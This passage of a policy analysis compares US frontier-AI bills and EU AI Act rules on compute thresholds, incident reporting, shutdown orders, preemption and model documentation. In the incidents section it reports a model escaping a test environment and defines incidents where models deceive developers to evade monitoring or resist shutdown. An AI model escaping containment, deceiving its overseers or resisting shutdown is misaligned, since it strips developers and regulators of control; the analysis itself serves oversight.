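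However, the duty has no fixed starting date. It begins a year after the Under Secretary first licenses an assessor that has capacity for a client, so a shortage of qualified applicants or delays by the Under Secretary would postpone it indefinitely.

Warner's bill would require developers to give the NSA access to a model at least 21 days before release, including the weights and the software needed to run them. The NSA would send back guidance that the developer would not have to follow. The developer would also have to enter the model in a public NIST registry before release, which is the closest thing in these bills to a notification.

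King & Spalding notes that release would not depend on the NSA finishing its tests, and that the bill provides no way to settle disagreements over the results. OpenAI's proposal is similar in that a developer could release its model if government testers missed their deadline. Khan argues that such a requirement works only to the extent that the testing agency has the staff and tools to keep up with releases, and the same would apply to the NSA's 21-day window.

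Anthropic's draft bill has disclosure requirements similar to those in the FRONTIER Act. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, developers would have to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and notify the Commerce Department of critical safety incidents. The bill would also protect whistleblowers.

### Incidents and near misses

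The FRONTIER Act counts four kinds of event as a critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out without authorisation
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of the model
- the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk

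Only the second requires that someone has been harmed. The third is potentially the broadest, because the bill does not define loss of control. A model that breaks out of a test environment, as one did the week the sponsors introduced the bill, has arguably escaped its developer's control even if engineers shut it down within the hour. A statement in a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office cited that escape as an example of what "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", so the sponsors presumably meant the bill to cover it. A developer's lawyers could still read the term more narrowly.

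The 72-hour period begins when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. The report can be about as brief as the one California requires, though the Under Secretary could require more by regulation.

Moran's bill allows seven days for reporting but covers much more. Developers would have to report capabilities as well as events, for instance if a model could materially speed up attacks on critical infrastructure or help people obtain biological weapons they otherwise could not. They would have to report evidence that a model can automate AI research unprompted, if this could seriously affect national security or public safety. They would also have to report signs that a model is trying to deceive its operators or resist being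 shut down. Such behaviour is exempt if it appears only in a test designed to elicit it and does not suggest that the model would act the same way in deployment.

The list also includes near misses, in which serious harm was likely and only luck prevented it. If a model gave a user workable instructions for a weapon, but the user lacked the skill to follow them, the developer would have to report the failure of its safeguards. The FRONTIER Act's definition would probably not cover this case.

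The Secretary would have 48 hours to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs of any report that involves an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. For less urgent matters, the text sets a 30-day limit for telling Congress about supplemental reports but no limit for initial reports, which looks like a drafting error.

In return for this reporting, developers would get strong legal protection. Nobody could use a report as evidence in a civil or criminal case against the company that filed it, and no government could use the information to regulate that company or bring an enforcement action against it. Officials could still use the information to enforce the reporting duty and to respond to a risk to national security or public safety. The company would also remain liable for anything proved with independent evidence.

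This trade is sensible for near misses, which a company could easily keep quiet. It is more questionable for stolen weights or actual harm, where the public has an interest in consequences as well as in learning from the event. The FRONTIER Act puts more weight on consequences. State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports, and could sue a developer that violated its reporting duties.

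### What officials could do with a report

The FRONTIER Act would impose a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation of its disclosure duties, with each day counting as a new violation. Failing to register would cost a developer $10,000 a day. Moran's bill would set a maximum penalty of $2 million a day. Warner's bill would set a minimum of $100,000 for each day that a model stays on the market without the required access, after a seven-day warning.

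Moran's bill would also let the Secretary issue subpoenas, inspect records and open investigations to find out whether a developer had reported everything it should. The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary no comparable power. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment of a very large developer and see the full supporting material, but would have to wait for smaller developers to report.

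The FRONTIER Act instead lets the Secretary of Commerce stop a model. If the Secretary makes a preliminary determination that a model's development, deployment or internal use presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary can immediately suspend or restrict it by provisional order. The developer then has ten days to request a hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To keep the suspension or restriction in place, the Secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days and requires a new finding for each renewal.

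Until a final order is issued, courts could review the provisional one only on constitutional grounds. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

The reports are only weakly connected to this power. An assessor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but assessors work only for very large developers. The Under Secretary must review every incident report from the other developers but doesn't have to pass any of them on.

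Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C. for an order before it could stop a model. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators and have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public, as Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, objected that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

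The draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, and the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

Bullock nevertheless called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had offered. He pointed out that it is weaker than the FRONTIER Act mainly on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns, the powers that a president hostile to a particular company could most easily abuse. He also thought its rules on evaluators' access to information were better. Hashim praised its provisions on company security and automated AI research.

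Anthropic has reason to worry about abuse. Besides the Pentagon's measures against it, the Trump administration forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* that the company fears the government enforcing rules against Anthropic more than it fears the government's inability to enforce rules against everyone.

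The FRONTIER Act seems to handle this problem better. It allows federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through the Secretary's orders, and a mistaken provisional order ends within weeks. Requiring a court hearing before any action would protect the developer more fully, but it would delay action in the cases that the draft defines as imminent.

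### Overriding state law

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing or incident reporting. States could still regulate companies that use AI, protect minors, apply general laws and set rules for their own purchases. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the targets. California might argue that its duties are not "new" because they have been in force since January 2026, but the sponsors plainly intended to displace them.

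The clause covers more developers than the duties that would replace those laws. It protects anyone who builds or trains an AI model, including developers who train with fewer than 10²⁶ operations and would owe nothing under the bill. If dangerous abilities appear in smaller models, the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold and a state could not require their developers to report.

State duties could also end before the federal ones begin. Preemption would presumably apply from enactment, since it has no separate starting date, but the incident reporting system could take 180 days to set up and developers would have a year to publish frameworks. Khan warned of this gap in OpenAI's proposal, which would also copy the state laws into federal law and then preempt them.

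In September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, backed the FRONTIER Act's requirement for independent audits, the first time the company had supported a federal mandate of that kind, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

The consumer group Public Knowledge opposed preemption in the June draft but changed its position after the sponsors limited it to the catastrophic risks that the bill addresses, according to a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, wants a single national standard. Its chief executive, Matt Schruers, argued in December that inconsistent state rules burden smaller businesses most, as Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. That argument applies better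 to state AI laws in general than to these laws, which cover only companies that can afford to train a frontier model.

Resistance comes from both parties. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, wrote a state bill that would have made frontier developers publish safety plans and report incidents. It died this year after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia told the same panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI", referring to the time limit on preemption in the June draft. His objection applies more strongly to H.R. 9925, whose preemption never expires.

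Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and leave the courts to settle direct conflicts between state and federal rules.

Anthropic's draft would preempt the same state laws and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The company had said in June that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law", and critics did not think the draft was strong enough. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, admitted that the preemption language was "not precise enough", and the company promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

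Trahan now wants the FRONTIER Act to leave in place state laws that are more protective than the act itself. She released a new summary with this change on 19 November but had not published the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Some comparisons under a floor would be easy. California's ordinary deadline of 15 days for incident reports is weaker than 72 hours, so the federal rule would override it. But a state might require reports within 24 hours for a shorter list of incidents, and someone would have to decide whether that was more protective overall. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide. A floor would also preserve much of the variation between states that companies hoped a federal law would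 remove.

### The position in December 2026

H.R. 9925 is still in committee. The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee in July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending before Energy and Commerce. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), Obernolte hoped in September for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December as part of a larger package. Also in September, 107 House Democrats asked the Speaker to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards. King & Spalding thought Warner's bill was unlikely to pass in its current form before the session ended. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

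They will do so in a different Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the November elections Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and a 56 to 44 majority in the Senate. It also cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. Besides the floor, her new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement.

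Moran's approach has also gained support in the House through the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which he co-chairs with two Democrats. The caucus has more than two dozen members and plans to help write AI bills and look into the causes of incidents.

These majorities are not enough to make law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. President Trump could also veto the bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, including about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. His administration has asked Congress for a single, minimally burdensome national standard, and it sent a letter opposing Fiefia's bill, which has reporting duties much like those in the FRONTIER Act. Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act removes full preemption, which was the bill's main appeal to people who share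 the administration's view.

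## Working out whether a model is covered, and notifying the European Commission

The AI Act leaves developers to work out whether their models meet its thresholds. A developer that expects to train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and offer it in the EU must notify the Commission, usually before training starts. The basic calculation is quick, but deciding which compute to count is harder. It is also increasingly doubtful that training compute alone can identify the models governments most need to know about.

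### Estimating training compute

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its size is the number of its parameters, the adjustable values that consist mostly of weights. For each token in training, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition), and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. That gives the standard estimate:

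training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the result is

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A model trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but below the 10²⁶ that California, New York and Illinois use. Its developer would have to notify the Commission and meet the EU's duties for systemic risk, but the three states would not treat the model as a frontier model.

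The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula for "dense" models, which use every parameter to process every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token. If the model above used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, the total would be about 3.6 × 10²⁴, below both thresholds.

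Developers can also calculate the number of operations from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their maximum speed and the average share of that speed they reach. For example, 20,000 chips that can each perform up to 10¹⁵ operations a second, and average 40% of that, perform 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations in about 52 days. Every operation counts equally, whatever the precision of its number format.

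Developers may estimate compute by any method if they judge the result accurate to within 30%. That margin makes no difference at 3.6 × 10²⁵, but a developer whose best estimate is 9 × 10²⁴ might actually have used 1.17 × 10²⁵ and missed a required notification. Under the guidelines, developers below the threshold should keep monitoring their compute during and after training. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

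### What else goes into the total

The 10²⁵ threshold applies to cumulative compute. The developer must generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including compute used before or after the main training run.

| Include | Leave out |
|---|---|
| The main training run, later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Evaluations and red-teaming |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including samples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is public |
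| Training any existing weights that the developer merges into the model or starts from | Training a "parent" model used to teach this one |
| | Training separate models that score outputs during reinforcement learning |
| | Research and failed experiments that only taught the staff something |

Synthetic data is material that one AI model produces for training another. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the computation used to generate all 100.

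The exclusion of parent models is the biggest gap in this list. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, called the parent. Suppose a parent with 2 trillion parameters took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train and generates a trillion tokens of training data for a smaller model. Generation takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this adds 4 × 10²⁴ operations to the smaller model's total. If training the smaller model takes another 5 × 10²⁴, its total is 9 × 10²⁴, which is under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ even though training the parent took 20 times the threshold.

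The parent model would need its own notification if the developer put it on the EU market. It is less clear whether a parent used only inside the company would need one. Under the guidelines, internal use counts as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the EU. A developer could argue that using a model only to train another meets neither condition.

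### The lower threshold for general-purpose models

The duties that apply to all general-purpose models, such as technical documentation and the summary of training data, depend on a separate threshold of 10²³ FLOP. This number comes from the guidelines, since the Act describes such models only in words. A model normally qualifies if it exceeds the threshold and can generate text or speech, or can generate images or video from a text prompt. For this threshold, the developer counts only the compute that directly updates the parameters, so it can leave out compute used to generate synthetic data.

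The Commission chose 10²³ because a recital in the Act (an explanatory passage before the articles) suggests that models with at least a billion parameters are general enough. It estimated the training compute of eight widely used models of roughly that size at between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³. Its consultation draft had proposed 10²², according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the figure after deciding that several models in its first sample, which academic groups and non-profits had trained for research, were not typical of what the Act should cover.

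Either part of the test can misclassify a model, and the guidelines allow for exceptions in both directions. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations that only transcribes speech is not a general-purpose model, because it can do just one kind of task. A model trained with fewer than 10²³ operations still counts as general-purpose if it competently performs a wide range of tasks.

Open-source developers have fewer duties. They do not need to write technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, and a foreign developer does not need a representative in the EU. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption is narrower than the industry's usual meaning of "open", because it excludes licences that forbid commercial use or require a separate agreement above a certain number of monthly users. It also does not apply to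 models with systemic risk.

### When someone else modifies the model

A company that fine-tunes another developer's model becomes the provider of the modified model if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For the model trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A company that spent 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP on further training would become the provider of a model with systemic risk and would have to notify the Commission itself. Its documentation could cover only the changes and the new data.

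Developers often keep secret how much compute they used to train a model. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate that amount, it must use a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for any other. Whether a company that uses 10²⁵ FLOP to modify the same model counts as a provider could therefore depend on whether the original developer has disclosed its compute.

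In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances. This spares thousands of small businesses from providers' obligations, but it has little to do with how dangerous a modification is. A short fine-tuning run can remove a model's safeguards using a tiny fraction of the original compute. The original developer remains responsible for assessing the risk of such a change, but has no control over what people do with downloaded weights.

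Under the guidelines, every version that a developer builds from its own main training run counts as the same model. The compute used for later versions is added to the model's total, so a model that started at 8 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations can cross the threshold a year after release if enough reinforcement learning follows. A company that sells five successive versions from one training run has at most one model to notify the Commission about.

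### The notification

Under Article 51 of the Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it exists, the Act presumes that a model has them if its training uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission's *Article 51* page, which carries the text as amended to July 2026, still gives that threshold.

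The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that the model will meet it, according to the Commission's *Article 52* page. Under the guidelines, companies should estimate the training compute before a large run begins, since they have to reserve chips for it well ahead. A developer that decided on 1 March to train a model using 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations would have to notify the Commission by 15 March, even if training started in May.

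The notice should contain the estimated compute to two significant figures and a description of how the developer arrived at it. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the developer files the notice through EU SEND, the secure platform it also uses for incident reports and model reports. The notice does not have to cover the model's expected abilities, the security of its weights or the location of the chips.

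The quarterly notices that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would have given officials far more information over time, but the EU's single notice is due sooner when a company plans a training run shortly before starting it. If a company decided on 20 April to start training on 1 May, Article 52 would require it to notify the Commission by 4 May, whereas its first notice under the Commerce rule would have been due in mid-July. The EU has no equivalent of the proposed US duty to report large computing clusters, so the Commission does not learn who could train a covered model until somebody plans to train one.

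### Arguing against classification

A developer can use its notification to argue that the model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks. It must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission also strongly advises the developer to describe the model's architecture, size, data and training methods, so a developer that contests its model's classification may reveal much more than one that accepts it.

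A developer's best argument will usually be that its model is well behind the most advanced ones. Under the guidelines, the level that counts as high-impact capabilities rises as the most advanced models improve. A model trained with just over 10²⁵ floating-point operations might have been among the best in the world in 2023 but be mediocre now. The Commission will consider how far the compute exceeds the threshold along with the benchmark evidence. It will not accept safeguards as proof that a model with high-impact capabilities is safe, because they are part of managing the risk.

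Making the argument does not suspend any duties. If the Commission intends to reject it, the developer can see a draft of the decision and respond. If the Commission accepts the argument, the additional duties end on the day it informs the developer. The developer must notify again if the facts change substantially or if the information it gave turns out to be seriously incomplete or misleading.

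### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can also designate a model itself, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises it. It uses criteria in an annex to the Act, such as the model's size, benchmark results and number of users. The Commission can therefore cover a distilled model that is capable but took little compute to train. The duties begin when the Commission informs the developer. The developer must then wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and the request must give new reasons.

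If a developer fails to give a required notification, the Commission can still designate its model. The duties then apply from the date the model met the threshold, and the developer can be fined. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

### Older models

Developers must bring models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 into compliance by 2 August 2027. They do not have to retrain these models if they cannot undo past actions, or if recovering information about the training data would be disproportionately hard, but they must disclose and justify the gaps.

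The extension covers the whole life of an older model. Because later versions count as the same model, a developer can apparently keep improving a model it first released in July 2025, and sell the results in the EU, for two years before the duties apply. Developers benefit less from the extension as they move to new training runs. For models that were still in training or planned on 2 August 2025, the Commission expected notifications within two weeks of that date, a year before it could fine anyone for not sending them.

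### Powerful models below 10²⁶

Developers rarely publish their training compute, so until recently outsiders could only guess how well the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations worked. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less compute than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) summarises his argument that compute has become an insufficient indicator of capability. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes Anthropic's remark that many of the models used "considerably less" and notes that the company's figure includes reinforcement learning.

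The three states' laws do not require a transparency report for a model below 10²⁶ operations, so Anthropic could have released most of its 2026 models without one. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov points out that the company's wording does not rule out that its largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more. If they did, Anthropic is still a frontier developer and needs a safety framework, but it does not have to produce separate documents for each of its other models.

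Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, concluded that the threshold should be lower. *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports him saying that the company regarded 10²⁶ as a starting point when it supported California's law, and that since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. That makes the recommendation more credible, although the company already faces a 10²⁵ threshold in the EU.

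McCandlish also said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold alone had left the Hugging Face breach outside the rules. It isn't clear how he could be sure of this, since the models involved were OpenAI's and he acknowledged that Anthropic does not know other developers' training figures.

### How quickly a threshold ages

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of capability. They combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for 179 models and assumed that

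capability = k × log(compute) + b

where k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, since the models in each family differ in size but share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six.

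At that rate, training that took 10²⁶ operations would take 10²⁶ ÷ 6², or about 2.8 × 10²⁴, two years later. A model just over the American threshold in 2024 could therefore be matched in 2026 by a model below the European threshold.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain, because it depends heavily on which Llama family supplies k.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Basis in the study | Compute needed after two years to match a 10²⁶ model |
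|---|---|---|
| None | Bottom of the range | 10²⁶ |
| 4 times | Llama 2 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 6 times | Average of the three families | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 20 times | Llama 3.1 | 2.5 × 10²³ |
| 50 times | Top of the range | 4 × 10²² |

Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result, which is far higher than earlier research found, but had no strong reason to drop it. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a LessWrong post, gives an even higher figure. One reader objected that this figure depended on including Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods.

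Even at the fourfold estimate, the matching model would need less than 10²⁵ operations within two years. At the sixfold estimate, the compute needed falls tenfold in about 15 months, so lowering the American threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would offset only those 15 months of progress.

Reinforcement learning further weakens the link between compute and capability. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, the reasoning training that produced OpenAI's o1 probably took less than 10% of the compute used in GPT-4o's pre-training, the main training run on large amounts of general data. Epoch AI expects the sum of compute from both kinds of training to become a worse guide to capability if reinforcement learning keeps producing more improvement per operation. It also estimates, in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that GPT-5 used less pre-training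 compute than GPT-4.5.

Kaplan's data show a similar pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pre-training result than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Small gaps mean little because the index combines tests run in different configurations, but the 12-point gap between o3 and GPT-4.5 is not small.

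### Raising or lowering the EU's threshold

Anthropic wants the American threshold lowered, but most of the pressure in Europe is to raise the existing one. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany want to reduce the burden on local companies and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio support a revision. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the 10²⁵ threshold within months.

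The two sides disagree about the threshold's purpose. If it is meant to cover every model above a certain level of danger, it has to fall as training becomes more efficient, but if it is meant to cover only the leading models of the day, it should rise as the leaders use more compute. The AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities favours the second reading. However, a model able to help with a biological weapon is still dangerous after a better model comes out. A higher threshold would let the AI Office concentrate on fewer developers, but the models no longer covered might be as dangerous as those that originally justified the rules.

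Article 51 requires the Commission to change the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and the Commission can do so without a new law. Its Joint Research Centre published six reports in October 2025 on categorising models, including compute thresholds and possible alternatives, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). The Commission lists the threshold as under review.

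### Alternatives to compute

Unlike the alternative measures, a model's training compute can be known before the model exists. It also costs little to estimate, and an authority can check it against records of chips and cloud use. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends compute as an imperfect proxy for risk that is best used as an initial filter. The paper accepts that some models trained with little compute could be dangerous, and expects the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually. A sixfold change every year is fast compared with the pace of legislation, but an initial filter can tolerate more error than a final test.

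Capability tests measure what governments care about more directly than compute does. A rule based on them would cover an efficient or distilled model that a compute threshold misses, and exempt a large but mediocre one. But developers can't run the tests until training has produced something to test, which is too late for a notice before training. The results also depend on how hard the tester tries, and the tester is usually the developer. Kaplan proposes combining tests of a finished model's abilities with measures of whether it can evade monitoring and how much AI contributed to developing new systems. The proposal also places independent evaluators inside the laboratories. This would be much more informative than counting operations, but also much more expensive.

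Pre-training loss is another possible measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories set common limits based partly on it. Unlike a count of operations, loss reflects improvements in pre-training methods, but it does not reflect what a model learns in reinforcement learning. Kaplan warns that a limit on loss alone could push developers to do more reinforcement learning instead, which has its own safety risks.

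A spending test applies to the company rather than the model. The FRONTIER Act's tiers work this way, but only for developers that have already trained a model above the 10²⁶ threshold. Used on its own, a spending test would cover every model from a large developer, however efficiently trained, including those kept for internal use. It would miss a small company that distilled a powerful model on a modest budget.

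No single test covers all of these cases, but the EU's combination of tests seems better than the American laws' 10²⁶ threshold alone. A notice containing one number and a short explanation takes so little work that asking too many developers for one does little harm. The AI Act now imposes both the notice and the more burdensome duties at 10²⁵, and leaves developers to argue for an exemption. It would make sense to keep the threshold for notification low and use evidence of capability to decide who owes the other duties.

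Designation is supposed to cover models that the compute threshold misses, but the Commission first has to know about a model and have workable criteria for designating it. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note from early 2026 made reviewing the compute threshold a priority for the year and postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk.

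## Documenting a model and reporting its capabilities and risks

The AI Office learns little from a notification except that a model exists, or soon will, and roughly how much compute it takes. Developers describe the model itself in other documents, most of which are due around release. In the EU, developers send the detailed ones to the AI Office or keep them on file until it asks for them. The American state laws require shorter documents but make developers publish them, and the states receive very little directly.

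### What every developer documents in the EU

According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the developer of any general-purpose model must write technical documentation for the authorities, separate documentation for companies that build products on the model, and a public summary of the training data. The developer must also have a policy for complying with copyright law, including a way to recognise when rights holders have opted out of data mining.

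Annex XI of the Act sets the minimum contents of the technical documentation. According to the European Commission, the documentation covers the model's architecture, training process, training and testing data, computing resources and energy consumption. Article 53 also requires the results of the developer's evaluations.

The compute and energy figures are comparable only if developers measure them the same way. In the earlier example, 20,000 chips run for 52 days. If each chip and its share of the server together draw one kilowatt, the run uses about 25 gigawatt-hours. A developer that also counts cooling might add 20% and report 30 gigawatt-hours. Article 53 lets the Commission prescribe methods of measurement for this reason.

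The AI Office receives this information only if it asks, and it may ask only for what is strictly necessary for its tasks at the time. National authorities must make their requests through the AI Office. The Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, a copy of one of the three parts of the Code of Practice, includes a form that marks whether each item is for the AI Office, national authorities or companies building on the model. Developers that follow the Code keep each version of the documentation until ten years after the model goes on the market, so officials investigating a problem in 2030 could still request a developer's 2026 description of its model, if they knew there was a reason to ask.

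The developer must give companies that build on its model a description of the model's intended tasks, technical specifications, integration requirements and types of training data, even if there is no investigation. If those companies need more information to understand the model's limits or meet their own legal duties, the developer normally has 14 days under the Code to answer.

### The public summary of training data

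The training data summary is the only one of these documents that every developer must publish. The Commission issued a compulsory template on 24 July 2025, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. Developers must state the types of data, the size of the datasets and where the data came from. The trade publication PYMNTS lists the main sources as public datasets, private datasets, material scraped from websites and data from users of the developer's own services.

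For scraped material, developers must name the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of data collected. Small and medium-sized companies must name only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. A large newspaper could probably tell from the list whether a developer had used its site, but the owner of a small blog probably could not.

The summary is also weak on private datasets. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, if a developer got a dataset from a third party without a commercial licence from the rights holders, it has to list the dataset only if its use is already publicly known. Otherwise a general description is enough. The summary therefore gives the least detail about datasets that outsiders would struggle to discover.

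The summary covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning after the main run. The European Commission explains that a developer that trains the model on new data must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. The summary is of limited use for safety because a reader might learn that a model trained on scientific papers, but not whether the developer removed the ones on dangerous viruses.

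### What the Code adds for the most capable models

Article 55 sets out the extra duties for developers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model using standardised methods, document their red-teaming, and protect both the model and its hardware from attack. Apart from incident reports, the article requires developers to do this work and keep records of it, but sets no date for sending the results to the AI Office.

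The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) supplies the dates and turns Article 55 into ten commitments, including a safety framework for the company and a model report for each model. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafting chairs say they wrote the chapter for about five to 15 companies. They warn that hundreds of models could pass the compute threshold within a few years, and urge the Commission to keep the duties focused on the most advanced ones.

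#### The safety framework

In the framework, a company describes how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. For each major risk, it defines measurable tiers of capability. One tier might be the ability to guide a novice through making a known biological weapon. At least one tier must be beyond the current model's capabilities, and the company must outline the safeguards it would need when a model reaches each tier.

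In its framework, the company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, along with its assumptions. These forecasts could be among the most useful information the AI Office receives, because it can compare them across companies and with what later happens. However, the Code does not limit how wide the range can be, so the forecasts could be too wide to mean much.

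A company must approve its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. It must review the framework every 12 months after release, or earlier if a serious incident or a change in the model casts doubt on the framework. In the review, the company must record any time it did not follow the framework, and why.

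#### The model report

The model report applies the framework to a particular model and explains why the company decided to go ahead. It contains:

- a description of the model, its training and its uses, including any role in developing or overseeing other models
- the instructions that the developer gives the model about how to behave
- a detailed case that the risks are acceptable, and the conditions under which that case would fail
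- every evaluation result relevant to those risks, with an account of how testers ran and scored each test
- the safeguards and their known limitations, and the kinds of attacker that the security measures are meant to stop
- outside evaluators' reports, if there are any, or a justification for not using an outside evaluator
- an outline of how the developer plans to improve the model over the next six months

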